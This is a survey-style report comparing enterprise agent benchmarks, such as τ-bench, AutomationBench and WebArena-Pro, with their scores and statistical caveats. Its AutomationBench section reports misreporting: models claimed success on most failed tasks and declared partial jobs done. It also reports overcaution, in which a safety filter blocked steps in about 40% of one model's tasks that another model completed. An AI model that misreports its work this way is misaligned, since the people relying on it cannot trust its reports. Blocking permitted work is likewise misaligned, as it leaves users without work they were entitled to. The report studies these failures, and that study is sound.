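Yao and colleagues wrote 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for an airline, where customers change, cancel or book flights. In 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, had a pass@1 of 61.2% for the shop and 35.2% for the airline. Its pass^8 for the shop was below 25%. An agent with a 61.2% chance of success on every task would have a pass^8 of only 2%, so GPT-4o could do some of the tasks quite reliably and was erratic on others.

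### τ²-bench: a customer with a phone

Mei only has to answer questions, but in technical support the customer often has to do part of the work, because they have the faulty device. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers have trouble with their phones. The agent has 13 functions for the company's records, such as one that turns on roaming for a phone line. The simulated customer has 30 functions that read or change a simulated phone. The agent cannot turn off the phone's airplane mode, so it has to notice that airplane mode might be the cause and ask the customer to check.

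In this setup, when the agent asks what the status bar shows, the model playing the customer calls a function and reports the result, so it has less opportunity to make things up. Some simulated customers also have a personality. One is a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with phones, and another is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and finds step-by-step instructions confusing. Agents generally did better with the administrator.

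A program builds the tasks by combining small faults. Each fault has one function that causes it (such as switching on airplane mode), one or more functions that fix it, and a check that the phone works again. The combinations give 2,285 tasks, from which the researchers chose 114 with two to nine faults each. The program can confirm that each task is solvable and that it stays unsolved until every fix is in place.

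The telecom grader runs only these final checks and does not compare whole databases. An agent that fixes the phone but also makes an unnecessary change could therefore pass, whereas it would fail in retail.

GPT-4.1 scored 34% on the telecom tasks, compared with 74% in retail and 56% for the airline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49% on telecom. To measure how much the customer added to the difficulty, the researchers gave the agent a written description of the problem and control of the phone as well. GPT-4.1's score rose by 18 points and that of OpenAI's o4-mini by 25. Guiding someone else was a large part of the difficulty, but long tasks were hard either way. With a customer involved, both models scored close to zero on tasks that took more than seven actions.

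### τ-Knowledge: rules the agent has to find

In the first three domains, the agent has the whole policy in its prompt. Real companies often have too many documents for that. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank with 698 documents covering accounts, cards, fees and staff procedures. Its 97 tasks each require, on average, information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 function calls.

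The agent also has to find most of its functions. It starts with 14, and another 51 appear only in the documents. For example, a procedure might mention the function for ordering a replacement card.

Many of the bank's rules affect one another. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a payment and raise their credit limit. The bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending, so the agent must handle the increase first, but many agents follow the order in which the customer asked. In another task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent payments require the agent to cancel it.

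The simulated customers now follow conditional rules as well as a script. For instance, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer says one has turned up in a jacket pocket. These rules let designers test whether an agent adapts when the facts change during the conversation.

Shi and colleagues let the agents search the documents in several ways. GPT-5.2 had the best result, 25.5%, when it searched the documents as files through a terminal. It also had the highest pass^4, 13.4%, when it used a search engine that matches meanings instead of exact words. Pasting all the documents into the prompt worked worse, with a best score of about 12%.

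Even when the researchers gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score was only 39.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5. Agents recommended an account with an eye-catching bonus when another paid more overall. Some also believed customers who falsely said that the bank had approved their disputes. These errors suggest that agents have trouble applying rules, which a better search engine would not fix.

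### τ³-bench and the best scores of 2026

Sierra combined the four domains in τ³-bench in March 2026 and added a voice version. A simulated caller may have an accent, a bad connection and street noise in the background, and may interrupt. Agents have to understand a spelled-out name or email address before they can look up anything. The top voice-agent score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, according to Sierra's *τ-voice*, while text agents that reason before answering reached about 85%.

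| Domain | Added | Tasks | Best score at launch | Best scores in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 2024 | 115 | 61.2% (GPT-4o) | over 80% |
| Airline | 2024 | 50 | 35.2% (GPT-4o) | over 80% |
| Telecom | 2025 | 114 | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | over 80% |
| Banking | 2026 | 97 | 25.5% (GPT-5.2) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) |

The "over 80%" comes from Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update on the banking results, which describes such scores as routine for the best models in the three older domains. Better models and repairs to faulty tasks each account for much of the rise. The top score on Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard is 58.8%, but 24 of its 50 tasks have known faults. Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, which covers the other 26, lists an agent that scored 83.1%. Some older results were also invalid. In December 2025, the Princeton researchers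 removed one agent from their *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because its prompt contained examples from the test.

Agents have more room to improve in banking. In Sierra's update, GPT-5.5 leads with a pass@1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. That pass^4 is about 54% higher than the 13.4% GPT-5.2 had reached. Sierra describes it as more than double the previous score because it compares it with 9.3%, the pass^4 of the earlier setup with the best pass@1. That setup used a different search method from the one that reached 13.4%. The newer tests also let each model choose among three search methods, so the gain may not come entirely from the model.

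GPT-5.5 averaged 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, because its queries were more specific. It also searched again when the conversation changed, for instance when a customer's growing frustration might call for a different procedure. Weaker models tended to search once at the start and keep to their plan.

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own independent tests of models, reports the highest banking scores: 51.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7% for Grok 4.6 and 50.5% for Muse Spark 1.3. One task is worth about one percentage point, so these three are effectively level, and each fails about half of the tasks. The gap between these scores and Sierra's could come partly from differences in setup.

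### Searching a large database against following strict rules

The two families are hard for different reasons. CRMArena-Pro's consumer company has 54,569 records in 25 linked objects, and much of the work is finding the relevant records and counting them correctly. The telecom company in τ²-bench has four customers and nine phone lines, so records are easy to find. Agents fail there by misreading a rule, missing a step or not getting what they need from the customer.

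A single-turn question in CRMArena-Pro often includes the rule that applies, or tells the agent to look for it in the help articles. In τ-bench's older domains, the agent has pages of policy and must work out which parts matter for the customer, including whether the policy forbids what the customer asks for. The banking domain also requires the agent to search through hundreds of documents, which makes it the closest of the τ-bench domains to CRMArena's kind of difficulty.

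CRMArena's scores should carry over best to other companies that use Salesforce, since they have the same query languages and much the same standard tables. τ-bench's functions don't belong to a real product, so its scores are weak evidence of whether an agent can operate a particular system. They are better evidence of whether it will stick to a policy while a customer pushes for something else, which matters on any platform.

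The consequences of a mistake also differ. A manager can check a wrong name from a CRMArena agent before acting on it, but a τ-bench agent that makes a mistake has already cancelled the flight or refunded the wrong item. A company that wants an agent to answer its managers' questions should therefore give more weight to CRMArena, and one that wants it to process refunds should give more weight to τ-bench and look at pass^k as well as pass@1.

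## Domain coverage: platforms, job functions and task templates

A company comparing these benchmarks also needs to know how much of its own work each one covers. Researchers measure coverage by counting four things, which are applications, job functions (such as customer support, HR or accounting), task templates, and the task instances that come from those templates.

WorkArena's size depends on whether one counts task instances or templates. *WebArena-Pro* lists it with 19,912 task instances, about 25 times as many as WebArena, while *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) counts templates and lists 33 tasks. The table below combines the two sets of counts. The WebArena-Pro row comes from its own paper, and the table follows *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) in treating both CRMArena benchmarks as a single Salesforce system.

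| Benchmark | Applications | "Domains" | Templates | Task instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 6 | 4 | 241 | 812 |
| WorkArena | 1 | 7 | 33 | 19,912 |
| CRMArena | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1,170 |
| CRMArena-Pro | 1 | 3 | 19 | 8,560 |
| τ-bench | 2 | 2 | not given | 165 |
| TheAgentCompany | 4 | 7 | 175 | 175 |
| WebArena-Pro | 20 | 6 | 300 | 300 |

WorkArena has the most instances and ties with TheAgentCompany for the most domains, but it runs on one platform and has fewer templates than most of the other benchmarks. WebArena-Pro has the most applications but few instances, and each of its tasks was written separately.

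The "Domain" column is the least reliable because benchmarks use the word differently. In τ-bench a domain is a type of business, and in WebArena-Pro it is a category of software, such as communication or analytics. WorkArena's seven domains are probably kinds of operation, such as filtering a list or filling in a form. EnterpriseBench (Vishwakarma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, uses "domain" to mean a job function, and its 500 tasks cover software engineering, HR, finance and administration. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest coverage of jobs, with tasks built around 60 occupations from O\*NET, a standard US classification. It has only 100 tasks, fewer than two per occupation, so it can give a rough picture of office work in general but little information about any one job.

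Even the counts of templates and instances vary by source. For WorkArena++, Li, Choe and colleagues count the 341 workflows as templates, while *WebArena-Pro* counts both versions of each workflow, for a total of 682. CRMArena-Pro's 8,560 instances are exactly twice the 4,280 questions described earlier, probably because Li, Choe and colleagues count the single-turn and multi-turn versions separately.

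### Tasks from one template are not independent evidence

WorkArena has a template in which a ServiceNow administrator acts as another user. When Bechard and colleagues tested terminal agents on 330 ServiceNow tasks, ten of the tasks required this. The agent failed all ten because the change of user depends on browser cookies, and it never worked out that it had to save them and send them back. Since the ten failures share a cause, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

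Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from each neighbourhood, since neighbours tend to resemble each other. They correct for it with a formula that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work. For a benchmark, it gives the number of independent tasks that would be as informative as the actual ones:

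n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of instances, m is the number of instances per template, and ρ is the correlation of outcomes within a template. If ρ is 0, an agent's results on any two instances of a template are independent, and n_eff equals n. If ρ is 1, the agent passes all or none of a template's instances, and n_eff equals the number of templates. The formula is exact only if every template has the same number of instances.

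WebArena has 812 / 241 ≈ 3.4 instances per template, and WorkArena has 19,912 / 33 ≈ 603. The table shows what their tasks are worth at three values of ρ, all of them assumed:

| | Instances | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 | 551 | 372 | 259 |
| WorkArena | 19,912 | 164 | 66 | 37 |

At ρ = 0.5, WorkArena's 19,912 instances are equivalent to fewer independent tasks than WebArena's 812. Adding more instances of the same templates would not help, because n_eff cannot exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, which is 66 for WorkArena. Ten instances per template already give an n_eff of 60, so researchers lose very little precision by running 330 WorkArena tasks instead of all 19,912.

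The difference also affects how precise a score is. For an agent that passes half of the tasks, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points with 19,912 independent tasks and about 12 points with 66. The wider margin applies to conclusions about ServiceNow work in general, so a company that needs only those 33 operations can rely on the score more.

Measured values of ρ differ widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) reports 0.87 to 0.91 across 30 models on industrial maintenance questions, with about 45 questions per underlying rule. At that correlation, its several thousand questions give only as much information as about 130 independent ones, too few to separate three leading models that scored within a point of each other. These are single questions, though, and ρ may be lower for agents, which work through many steps and so have more ways to fail on one instance and pass the next.

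The spread of OpenAI o1's scores across CRMArena's nine task types gives a rough estimate for ρ of 0.1 when the model wrote its own queries and 0.2 when it used ready-made functions. At those values, CRMArena's 1,170 questions would be worth roughly 40 to 80 independent ones. The correlation within a single template could be higher, because some task types may mix several templates.

GPT-4's best setup passed about 117 WebArena tasks. Those passes would have covered nearly 100 templates if outcomes were independent, and about 35 if the agent always passed all or none of a template. Zhou and colleagues report passes in 61 templates, and GPT-4 passed every instance in only four of them. Outcomes within a template are therefore clearly correlated but far from identical. A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess for WebArena and probably too high for CRMArena. *ClawsBench* reports a correlation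 of 0.48, but that is between repeated runs of the same task.

Accounting for tasks that share a template can overturn a result. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) compares a small data-analysis agent with a model more than four times its size on 80 tasks. The small agent led by 23.7 points. Resampling individual tasks to estimate the uncertainty made the lead look real, but resampling whole families of tasks from the same template gave a range from −12.5 to +56.2 points, which includes zero.

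### What a score on one platform says about another

Much office software requires the same few operations, which is the main reason to expect skills to carry over. *Back to Basics* (2026) uses 136 labels to describe the operations needed for 15,727 tasks from WebArena and three other web benchmarks. Only 22 labels occur in just one benchmark. Excluding one benchmark that consists almost entirely of product searches, three kinds of operation (searching, filtering and extracting information) make up 61% of the labels. The overlap shows that the tasks are alike, but not that an agent able to filter one list can filter another.

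Some skill carries over, since the small model that Lù and Reddy trained on WebArena's sites also improved on WorkArena. But models with the same WebArena score can perform differently on other benchmarks. The trained model and Qwen3.5-27B, which is three times its size and did not have this training, both score 41.5% on WebArena, while the larger model leads by 57.0% to 51.5% on WorkArena and by 18.9% to 9.7% on the L2 workflows of WorkArena++.

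The best evidence comes from running the same models on several platforms. Bechard and colleagues did this with tasks adapted from WorkArena (ServiceNow) and WebArena (GitLab), and with new tasks on ERPNext, which companies use for work such as invoicing and purchasing. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

| Model | ServiceNow, browser | GitLab, browser | ERPNext, browser | ServiceNow, terminal | GitLab, terminal | ERPNext, terminal |
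|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 79.1 | 80.2 | 76.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.4 | 82.9 | 61.8 | 73.6 | 76.5 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.4 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 77.0 | 71.3 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 84.6 | 65.2 | 78.5 | 79.8 | 73.9 |

In a browser, the four models' scores span 3.2 points on GitLab, 15.5 on ServiceNow and 19.8 on ERPNext. Gemini scores highest on GitLab, by a margin that could be chance, and lowest on ServiceNow, so the GitLab results would have been nearly useless for choosing a browser agent for ServiceNow. With a terminal, the ranking is more consistent: Opus comes first and Gemini second on all three platforms, though often by small margins.

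Bechard and colleagues also let a terminal agent keep notes from one task to the next, which shows what it had to learn about each platform. It wrote 25 files about ERPNext, 11 about ServiceNow and two about GitLab, and the notes raised its success rate by 5.3, 3.4 and 1.6 points respectively. Most of the notes were details useful only on that platform, such as which API field corresponds to which on-screen label, or which values a field accepts. In ERPNext, for example, setting the field "so_required" to 1 allows invoices without a sales order, the opposite of what the name suggests.

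WebArena-Pro includes two file-storage applications, NextCloud and MyDrive, that have different APIs, folder structures and permissions.

GitLab probably needed so few notes because the models had already learned its well-documented API in training. A good GitLab score therefore probably overstates how well an agent would do on a company's in-house software, which no model has seen. An agent's general software skills carry over reasonably well, but it has to learn the conventions of each new system. A company can find out how much this matters by testing an agent on a few dozen of its own tasks, each from a different template.

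### Few benchmarks represent an organisation

A benchmark can cover many platforms and job functions without giving the agent anyone to work with. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes an HR employee who has to determine some employees' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the information is spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and several other people. Some of it conflicts, some is confidential, and there is a deadline.

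From research on organisations, Barres and colleagues derived six conditions that make work hard in this way. They then looked for them in 522 prominent benchmarks, which they drew from two public indices, award-winning or specially featured papers at six conferences, and AI companies' reports on their own models. Claude Opus 5.5 read each paper and had to support every label with an exact quotation. Only 118 of the benchmarks, or 23%, claim to include any of the six conditions:

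| Condition | Benchmarks that claim it |
|---|---|
| Scattered, conflicting or unwritten information | 66 |
| Circumstances that change during the work | 45 |
| People with different interests, or rewards and penalties | 44 |
| Deadlines, waiting and the order of steps | 34 |
| Limits on who may decide or approve | 27 |
| Dependence on other people's work | 19 |

Although 60% of the papers mention at least one condition somewhere, for instance as a limitation, only 16% measure how a condition affects agents' results. The benchmarks that include a condition tend to do so in the same few ways. Of the 66 with difficult information, only four have colleagues who hold any of it. The most common form of limited authority is a written policy, as in τ²-bench.

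The share of benchmarks that include a condition has risen from 1 of 49 before 2023 to 42 of 129 in 2026, although part of this rise comes from the indices now favouring tests of agents. Barres and colleagues also looked at 523 conference benchmarks chosen because they involve organisations or games. Of these, 77% include at least one condition, so suitable tests exist but rarely become prominent.

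The 23% includes only benchmarks whose papers mention approvals, so the true share may be somewhat higher. The labels also depend on a single model's reading. Errors from either source are unlikely to change the main finding because the gap between 23% and 60% is wide. Barres is also the first author of τ²-bench and discloses this where the survey uses that benchmark as an example.

### What a pooled score hides

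One way to get broader coverage is to combine existing benchmarks. *EGI-Bench* puts eight of them behind one command-line interface: CRMArena, HERB, PersonaBench, UserBench, MCP-Universe, MCPEval, BenchForce and LoCoBench. Together they test abilities including customer-record work, searching mixed documents, planning over several turns and software engineering. The shared interface makes them easier to use together, since they otherwise have different software and scoring rules. To compute an overall score, *EGI-Bench* sorts detailed measures from each benchmark into six groups of abilities and combines those, rather than averaging the eight results.

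In a shortened version of the test, 14 models scored between 39.4 (GPT-4o mini) and 66.6 (GPT-5.5). GPT-5.5 led on completing tasks and planning, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on using tools and finding information, Claude Opus 4.5 on engineering quality, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on safety and knowing when not to answer. A bank that cares most about an agent refusing improper requests would therefore pick the wrong model if it looked only at the total score.

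Differences between platforms can also cancel out in an overall average. Across all 729 tasks in Bechard and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 passed 73.4% with a browser and 73.5% with a terminal, but the browser was 10.1 points better on GitLab and the terminal was 7.6 points better on ServiceNow. A company that uses only one of these platforms would want the result for that platform.

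## Tasks that cross several applications

Few companies run on a single platform, and even a refund may involve a shop system, a payment service and a mailbox. A cross-application task needs information from, or changes in, two or more applications with separate data.

### What counts as crossing

A long task can stay within one application. In WorkArena++, an agent may need many clicks to find and delete duplicate expenses, but all the expenses are in one list.

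A task that moves between modules of one platform does not cross applications, because the modules share their data. In WorkArena++, for example, an agent setting up a new employee goes from the user list to the laptop catalogue, but both are part of ServiceNow.

The number of browser tabs also doesn't determine whether a task crosses applications. An employee can have one application's order list and return form open in two tabs, and an agent with a terminal can move data between five applications without opening a browser.

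By this definition, WorkArena and CRMArena have no cross-application tasks, and only 48 of WebArena's 812 tasks (6%) involve more than one site.

### What crossing adds to a task

When a task spans several applications, the agent has to work out which one holds the information it needs. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) found that agents often assumed a piece of data was in the customer-records system when it was in a spreadsheet, and stopped looking when a general search found nothing.

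The same customer may also appear under different identifiers, such as an account number in the sales system, an email address in the help desk, and a manually typed name in a spreadsheet. Within one platform, links between records show which ones belong to the same customer, but across applications the agent has to work this out. In one *WebArena-Pro* task, which required emailing a sales contact called Leon Green, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an acceptable message but sent it to the wrong Leon address.

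The agent also has to copy values between applications without changing them. Another task in the same benchmark is to email Bob the price of Spotify Premium, which is C$11.99 a month in the finance application. Qwen 3.6 27B wrote $9.99, used the wrong address for Bob and reported that it had finished.

The last difficulty is that a task can fail partway through. Separate applications rarely offer a way to group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, as a single database can. An agent that fails at the third step therefore leaves the changes from the first two in place. Running the task again may make things worse if the agent doesn't detect what the first attempt already changed.

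### One meeting conflict in five applications

A published AutomationBench task shows how these difficulties combine with ordinary ones. A Zoom meeting and a Google Calendar event overlap at 2 pm on 20 February 2026. The agent has to check a spreadsheet to see which has priority, add "[RESCHEDULED]" to the title of the other one, and post a summary with both meetings' ID numbers in a Slack channel called #ops-updates. A successful run goes like this:

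1. The agent lists the Zoom meetings. Two of the four start at 2 pm, but one already has "[RESCHEDULED]" in its title, so the conflict must involve the other, a product review with outside partners.
2. It lists the calendar events and finds a strategy session at 2 pm, with the chief technology officer attending. The description of another event mentions 2 pm, but that event starts at a different time.
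3. It reads the priority rules in the spreadsheet. A meeting with a top executive ranks first and one with outside guests ranks third, so the strategy session keeps its slot.
4. If it checks the mailbox, it finds a partner asking for the product review to take priority. The policy lets only the company's own leaders change the rules, so the agent ignores the request.
5. It renames the Zoom meeting and posts the summary.

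The grader makes 11 checks. Five cover the required end state, such as the new Zoom title and both ID numbers in the Slack message. The other six cover forbidden actions, such as renaming any other meeting or posting in the general channel. An agent that renames the right meeting but forgets the Slack message gets zero, the same as one that did nothing.

Most of the traps in this task have little to do with using several applications. Picking the right one of two 2 pm meetings, or ignoring a pushy email, would be just as hard in a single application. The instruction also names the relevant applications, so the agent doesn't have to search for the data.

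A second example, on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, depends more on combining information from several applications. The agent has to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The sales system has three deals with nearly identical company names. A spreadsheet lists two exchange rates and two customer tiers, and only the newest of each is valid, so the €120,000 deal is worth $156,000 and the customer is in the top tier. An email gives the rules on whom to notify, and an agent that used the old tier would notify the wrong team. The rules also require notifying the support team if the customer has an urgent open case, and Meridian's is filed under its parent company.

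### How AutomationBench works

Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, which sells software that connects other companies' applications. They took their workflow patterns from requests that customers had sent along with negative feedback on Zapier's own agent product. They then used language models to help write the tasks and inspected samples by hand.

All 47 applications are simulations, including versions of Gmail, Google Sheets, Slack and Salesforce. Each copies the form of the real product's API, including its required fields and error messages. There are no web pages or logins. The tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and HR, with 100 public tasks for each function and a slightly larger hidden set.

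Official scores come from the hidden tasks, so developers cannot write hints for them as they could for WebArena. The public tasks are for research. For example, *StarHarness* (2026) uses the finance tasks to test a specialised harness.

The agent has two tools. One takes keywords, searches descriptions of about 500 API operations and returns the five best matches. The other sends a request to one of those operations. To rename a Zoom meeting, for example, the agent has to search for a suitable operation, read how it works and write the request. It gets a single instruction and cannot ask questions. It can take up to 50 steps, though Claude Opus 4.7 averaged only 12.6.

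AutomationBench grades the end state with fixed rules and no model judge, which makes its verdicts consistent but sometimes literal. In another published task, the agent has to add a fire drill to a project list and "let #ops-updates know". The grader checks for the text "Due: 2026-02-18" in the Slack message. Unless the data shown to the agent specifies that wording, a clear message giving the date as 18 February would fail.

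### Scores below 10% in April 2026

| Model | Tasks passed | Failures that the model reported as successes | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.9% | 72% | $1.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.6% | 91% | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.6% | 84% | $1.93 |

The false reports matter as much as the low scores. Opus failed 90.1% of the tasks and reported success in 72% of those failures, or 65% of all tasks. Even if it also reported success on every task it passed, only about one in eight of its success messages was true. An employee would have to check every application involved, which is much of the work the agent was meant to save.

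When a task involved a list of emails or sales leads, agents often processed only some of the items and then reported the job as done. They also paraphrased text they had to copy exactly.

Opus and Gemini had nearly equal scores but passed mostly different tasks. Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus passed, and together they passed about 17% of all tasks. The models may have different strengths, or each may pass hard tasks only occasionally. Zapier finds that a model's total score usually changes by less than one point between runs, but the model could still pass different tasks each time, and the published scores come from single runs.

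The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97% on a control set of simple workflows with explicit instructions and no misleading records, but 1.5% on the real benchmark, so the interface was not what made the tasks hard.

Shepard and Salimans also gave models only the tools that each task required, which helped only a little. Gemini's score rose from 9.6% to 14.3% and Haiku's from 1.5% to 3.8%. But when they added a hint sheet that said which operations to call and gave clues about what to enter, small models scored roughly 80% to 100%. The hints did not include the actual values, so the agents still had to look those up and copy them between applications. This suggests that moving data was much easier for the agents than working out where to look and what to do. But the hints probably also gave away some of the decisions, so the result does not cleanly separate the two skills.

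Shepard and Salimans designed AutomationBench's tasks so that current models would fail them, and made easy ones harder. The benchmark also has no matched set of single-application tasks, so the 9.9% figure can't show how much of the difficulty comes from working across applications.

### AutomationBench scores since April

The best score rose almost sixfold in seven months. GPT-6 Astra reached 41.4% in September 2026, when the next best model that Zapier named had 28.8%, according to eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*. In November, Google reported 56.3% for Gemini 4 Neon, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026). Zapier has kept correcting faulty tasks, and these corrections may explain a little of the rise.

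The best score for each business function on Zapier's leaderboard varies widely:

| Function | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 68.0% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Operations | 68.0% | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Finance | 65.0% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Sales | 59.0% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Support | 46.0% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| HR | 43.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra |

Each function has little more than 100 tasks, so each score has a margin of error of nine or ten points. The gap between marketing and HR is larger than that, but the order within the top four could easily be due to chance.

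A safety filter can also affect the score. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, but its filter blocked steps in about 40% of the tasks, and an older model, Claude Opus 5, completed those steps. Zapier does not consider that score directly comparable with the others.

Artificial Analysis reports much higher scores for the same benchmark. It runs 657 of Zapier's hidden tasks but gives partial credit, according to *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026). Zapier's nearly 12,000 checks, about 18 per task, are either objectives the agent should achieve or guardrails it should not break. The score is the share of objectives that the agent completes without breaking a guardrail. An agent that renames the right Zoom meeting and breaks no guardrail but forgets the Slack message earns part of the credit.

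On Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, Gemini 4 Neon scores 79.3% and completes 94% of all objectives, but passes only 56.3% of the tasks by Zapier's rule. A company that wants the agent to work unsupervised in its systems should use the pass rate, while one whose employees review and finish the agent's work could reasonably use a higher figure.

### WebArena-Pro: single-site and cross-site tasks side by side

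Unlike AutomationBench, WebArena-Pro can be used to compare how agents perform on single-application and cross-application tasks. Of its 300 tasks, 204 use one application and 96 use two or more of the benchmark's 20, and every agent attempts both groups. In a cross-application task, an agent might have to read a support ticket about failing VPN connections, then create a page in a notes application that summarises the ticket and names the person responsible.

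The agents mainly work through a browser, as in WebArena, but the software is less familiar. Nine of the applications are existing open-source programs. The researchers built the other 11 with AI assistance, modelling them on services such as Dropbox, Notion and Airbnb. Each application resets before every task. Of the 300 tasks, 79 depend on audio or video, such as finding out what happens in a clip, so the benchmark covers more than office work.

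Each task has several criteria, and the agent must meet all of them. A program checks what it can in the application's data, and a language model judges the rest. That model agreed with human graders on 89.5% of individual criteria.

The table shows seven of the 13 agents. The last column is the square of the single-site score, for the comparison below.

| Agent | Single-site | Cross-site | Gap in points | Single-site squared |
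|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.7% | 55.2% | 10.5 | 43% |
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | 67.2% | 52.1% | 15.1 | 45% |
| OpenCode with Kimi 3.1 Pro | 66.2% | 49.0% | 17.2 | 44% |
| OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | 59.8% | 46.9% | 12.9 | 36% |
| OpenCode with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.9% | 37.5% | 15.4 | 28% |
| GenericAgent with Gemma 4 31B | 38.2% | 13.5% | 24.7 | 15% |
| GenericAgent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.8% | 9.4% | 23.4 | 11% |

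Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode are programming harnesses that here also control a browser. GenericAgent is a simpler browser harness. Claude Code and Codex tied for the highest overall score, 62.3%.

All 13 agents did worse on the cross-site tasks, but with only 96 of those, some of the gap could be chance. The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if the researchers had written a different set of tasks of the same kind. For the gap between two groups it is

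SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of tasks. For Claude Code, that is √(0.657 × 0.343/204 + 0.552 × 0.448/96), or about 6.1 points. Its gap of 10.5 points is 1.7 standard errors, which falls short of the usual threshold of two. Codex's gap of 15.1 points is about 2.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation for it.

Claude Code has the smallest gap between single-site and cross-site pass rates of the five programming agents, but this is not good evidence that it handles cross-site tasks best. It passed only three more cross-site tasks than Codex (53 to 50) and three fewer single-site tasks (134 to 137).

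All 13 agents attempted the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the 96 cross-site tasks happened to be hard for some reason other than spanning several sites, every agent would still do worse on them.

### Is crossing harder than doing two tasks?

A cross-site task contains at least two pieces of work, so an agent should do worse on it than on a single-site task even if moving between applications were effortless. Suppose each task consisted of two pieces, each as hard as an average single-site task, and success on one did not affect success on the other. An agent with a 65.7% pass rate would then complete both 0.657² = 43% of the time, and Codex would do so 45% of the time.

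Claude Code scored 55.2% and Codex 52.1%, both above these predictions. The other three programming agents also beat their predictions, by 5 to 11 points, while the two GenericAgent setups in the table scored a point or two below theirs. The WebArena-Pro results therefore show no clear sign that crossing applications makes a task harder for an agent, beyond the extra work.

This comparison also does not show that crossing sites adds no difficulty. Reading one ticket and creating one page are probably each easier than an average single-site task, in which case squaring the single-site rate gives too low a prediction. If a typical cross-site task took no more work than a single-site one, the right comparison would be the single-site rate of 65.7%, and Claude Code's entire shortfall from it would be due to crossing sites. The estimates are also imprecise, and Codex beats its predicted rate by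 only about one standard error.

The two groups were not matched for length, which matters because each agent could take at most 50 browser actions. Across eight GenericAgent setups, 52% of the failed runs ended at that limit, compared with 14.5% for the programming agents. In the VPN task, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro spent all 50 actions in the ticket application and never opened the notes application. Kimi 3.1 Pro gathered order and contact details from two applications and filled in a sales order in a third, then ran out of steps before saving it. A higher limit might have let both runs succeed, so they are weak evidence of how well the agents work across applications.

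A better test would use two versions of the same task, one with all the data in a single application and the other with it split between two. Any remaining difference in results would then come from having to work across applications.

### EnterpriseOps-Gym: crossing without the search

Unlike AutomationBench, *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the right tools for each task. The researchers, most of them at ServiceNow, built a simulated company with 164 database tables and 512 functions, with help from over 160 people. The benchmark covers customer service, HR, IT service management, email, calendar, team chat and file storage. An eighth category, Hybrid, contains tasks that span several of these.

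Specialists wrote the 1,150 tasks and carried out each one by hand, taking 9 steps on average and up to 34. A run passes only if it meets every condition checked by database queries, an average of 5.3 per task. Most of the published Hybrid scores are whole multiples of 1/153, so there are probably 153 Hybrid tasks, 13% of the total.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score, 37.4%. By category, it scored as follows:

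| Category | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Email | 51.9% |
| Team chat | 50.0% |
| File storage | 49.5% |
| Calendar | 43.2% |
| Customer service | 34.2% |
| HR | 32.1% |
| Hybrid | 30.7% |
| IT service management | 23.8% |

Hybrid tasks were harder than tasks in everyday office tools but easier than IT service management tasks, which stay within one system. Weaker models did relatively well on Hybrid tasks. Qwen3-30B passed 15.7% of them but no more than 7.6% in customer service, HR or IT service management. Difficulty therefore seems to depend at least as much on which applications a task uses, and how strict their rules are, as on how many it uses. A fair estimate of the difficulty added by crossing applications would compare each Hybrid task with tasks that use the same applications separately.

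The commercial models' average score fell from about 35% on 4-step tasks to under 20% on 16-step tasks, regardless of which applications the tasks involved.

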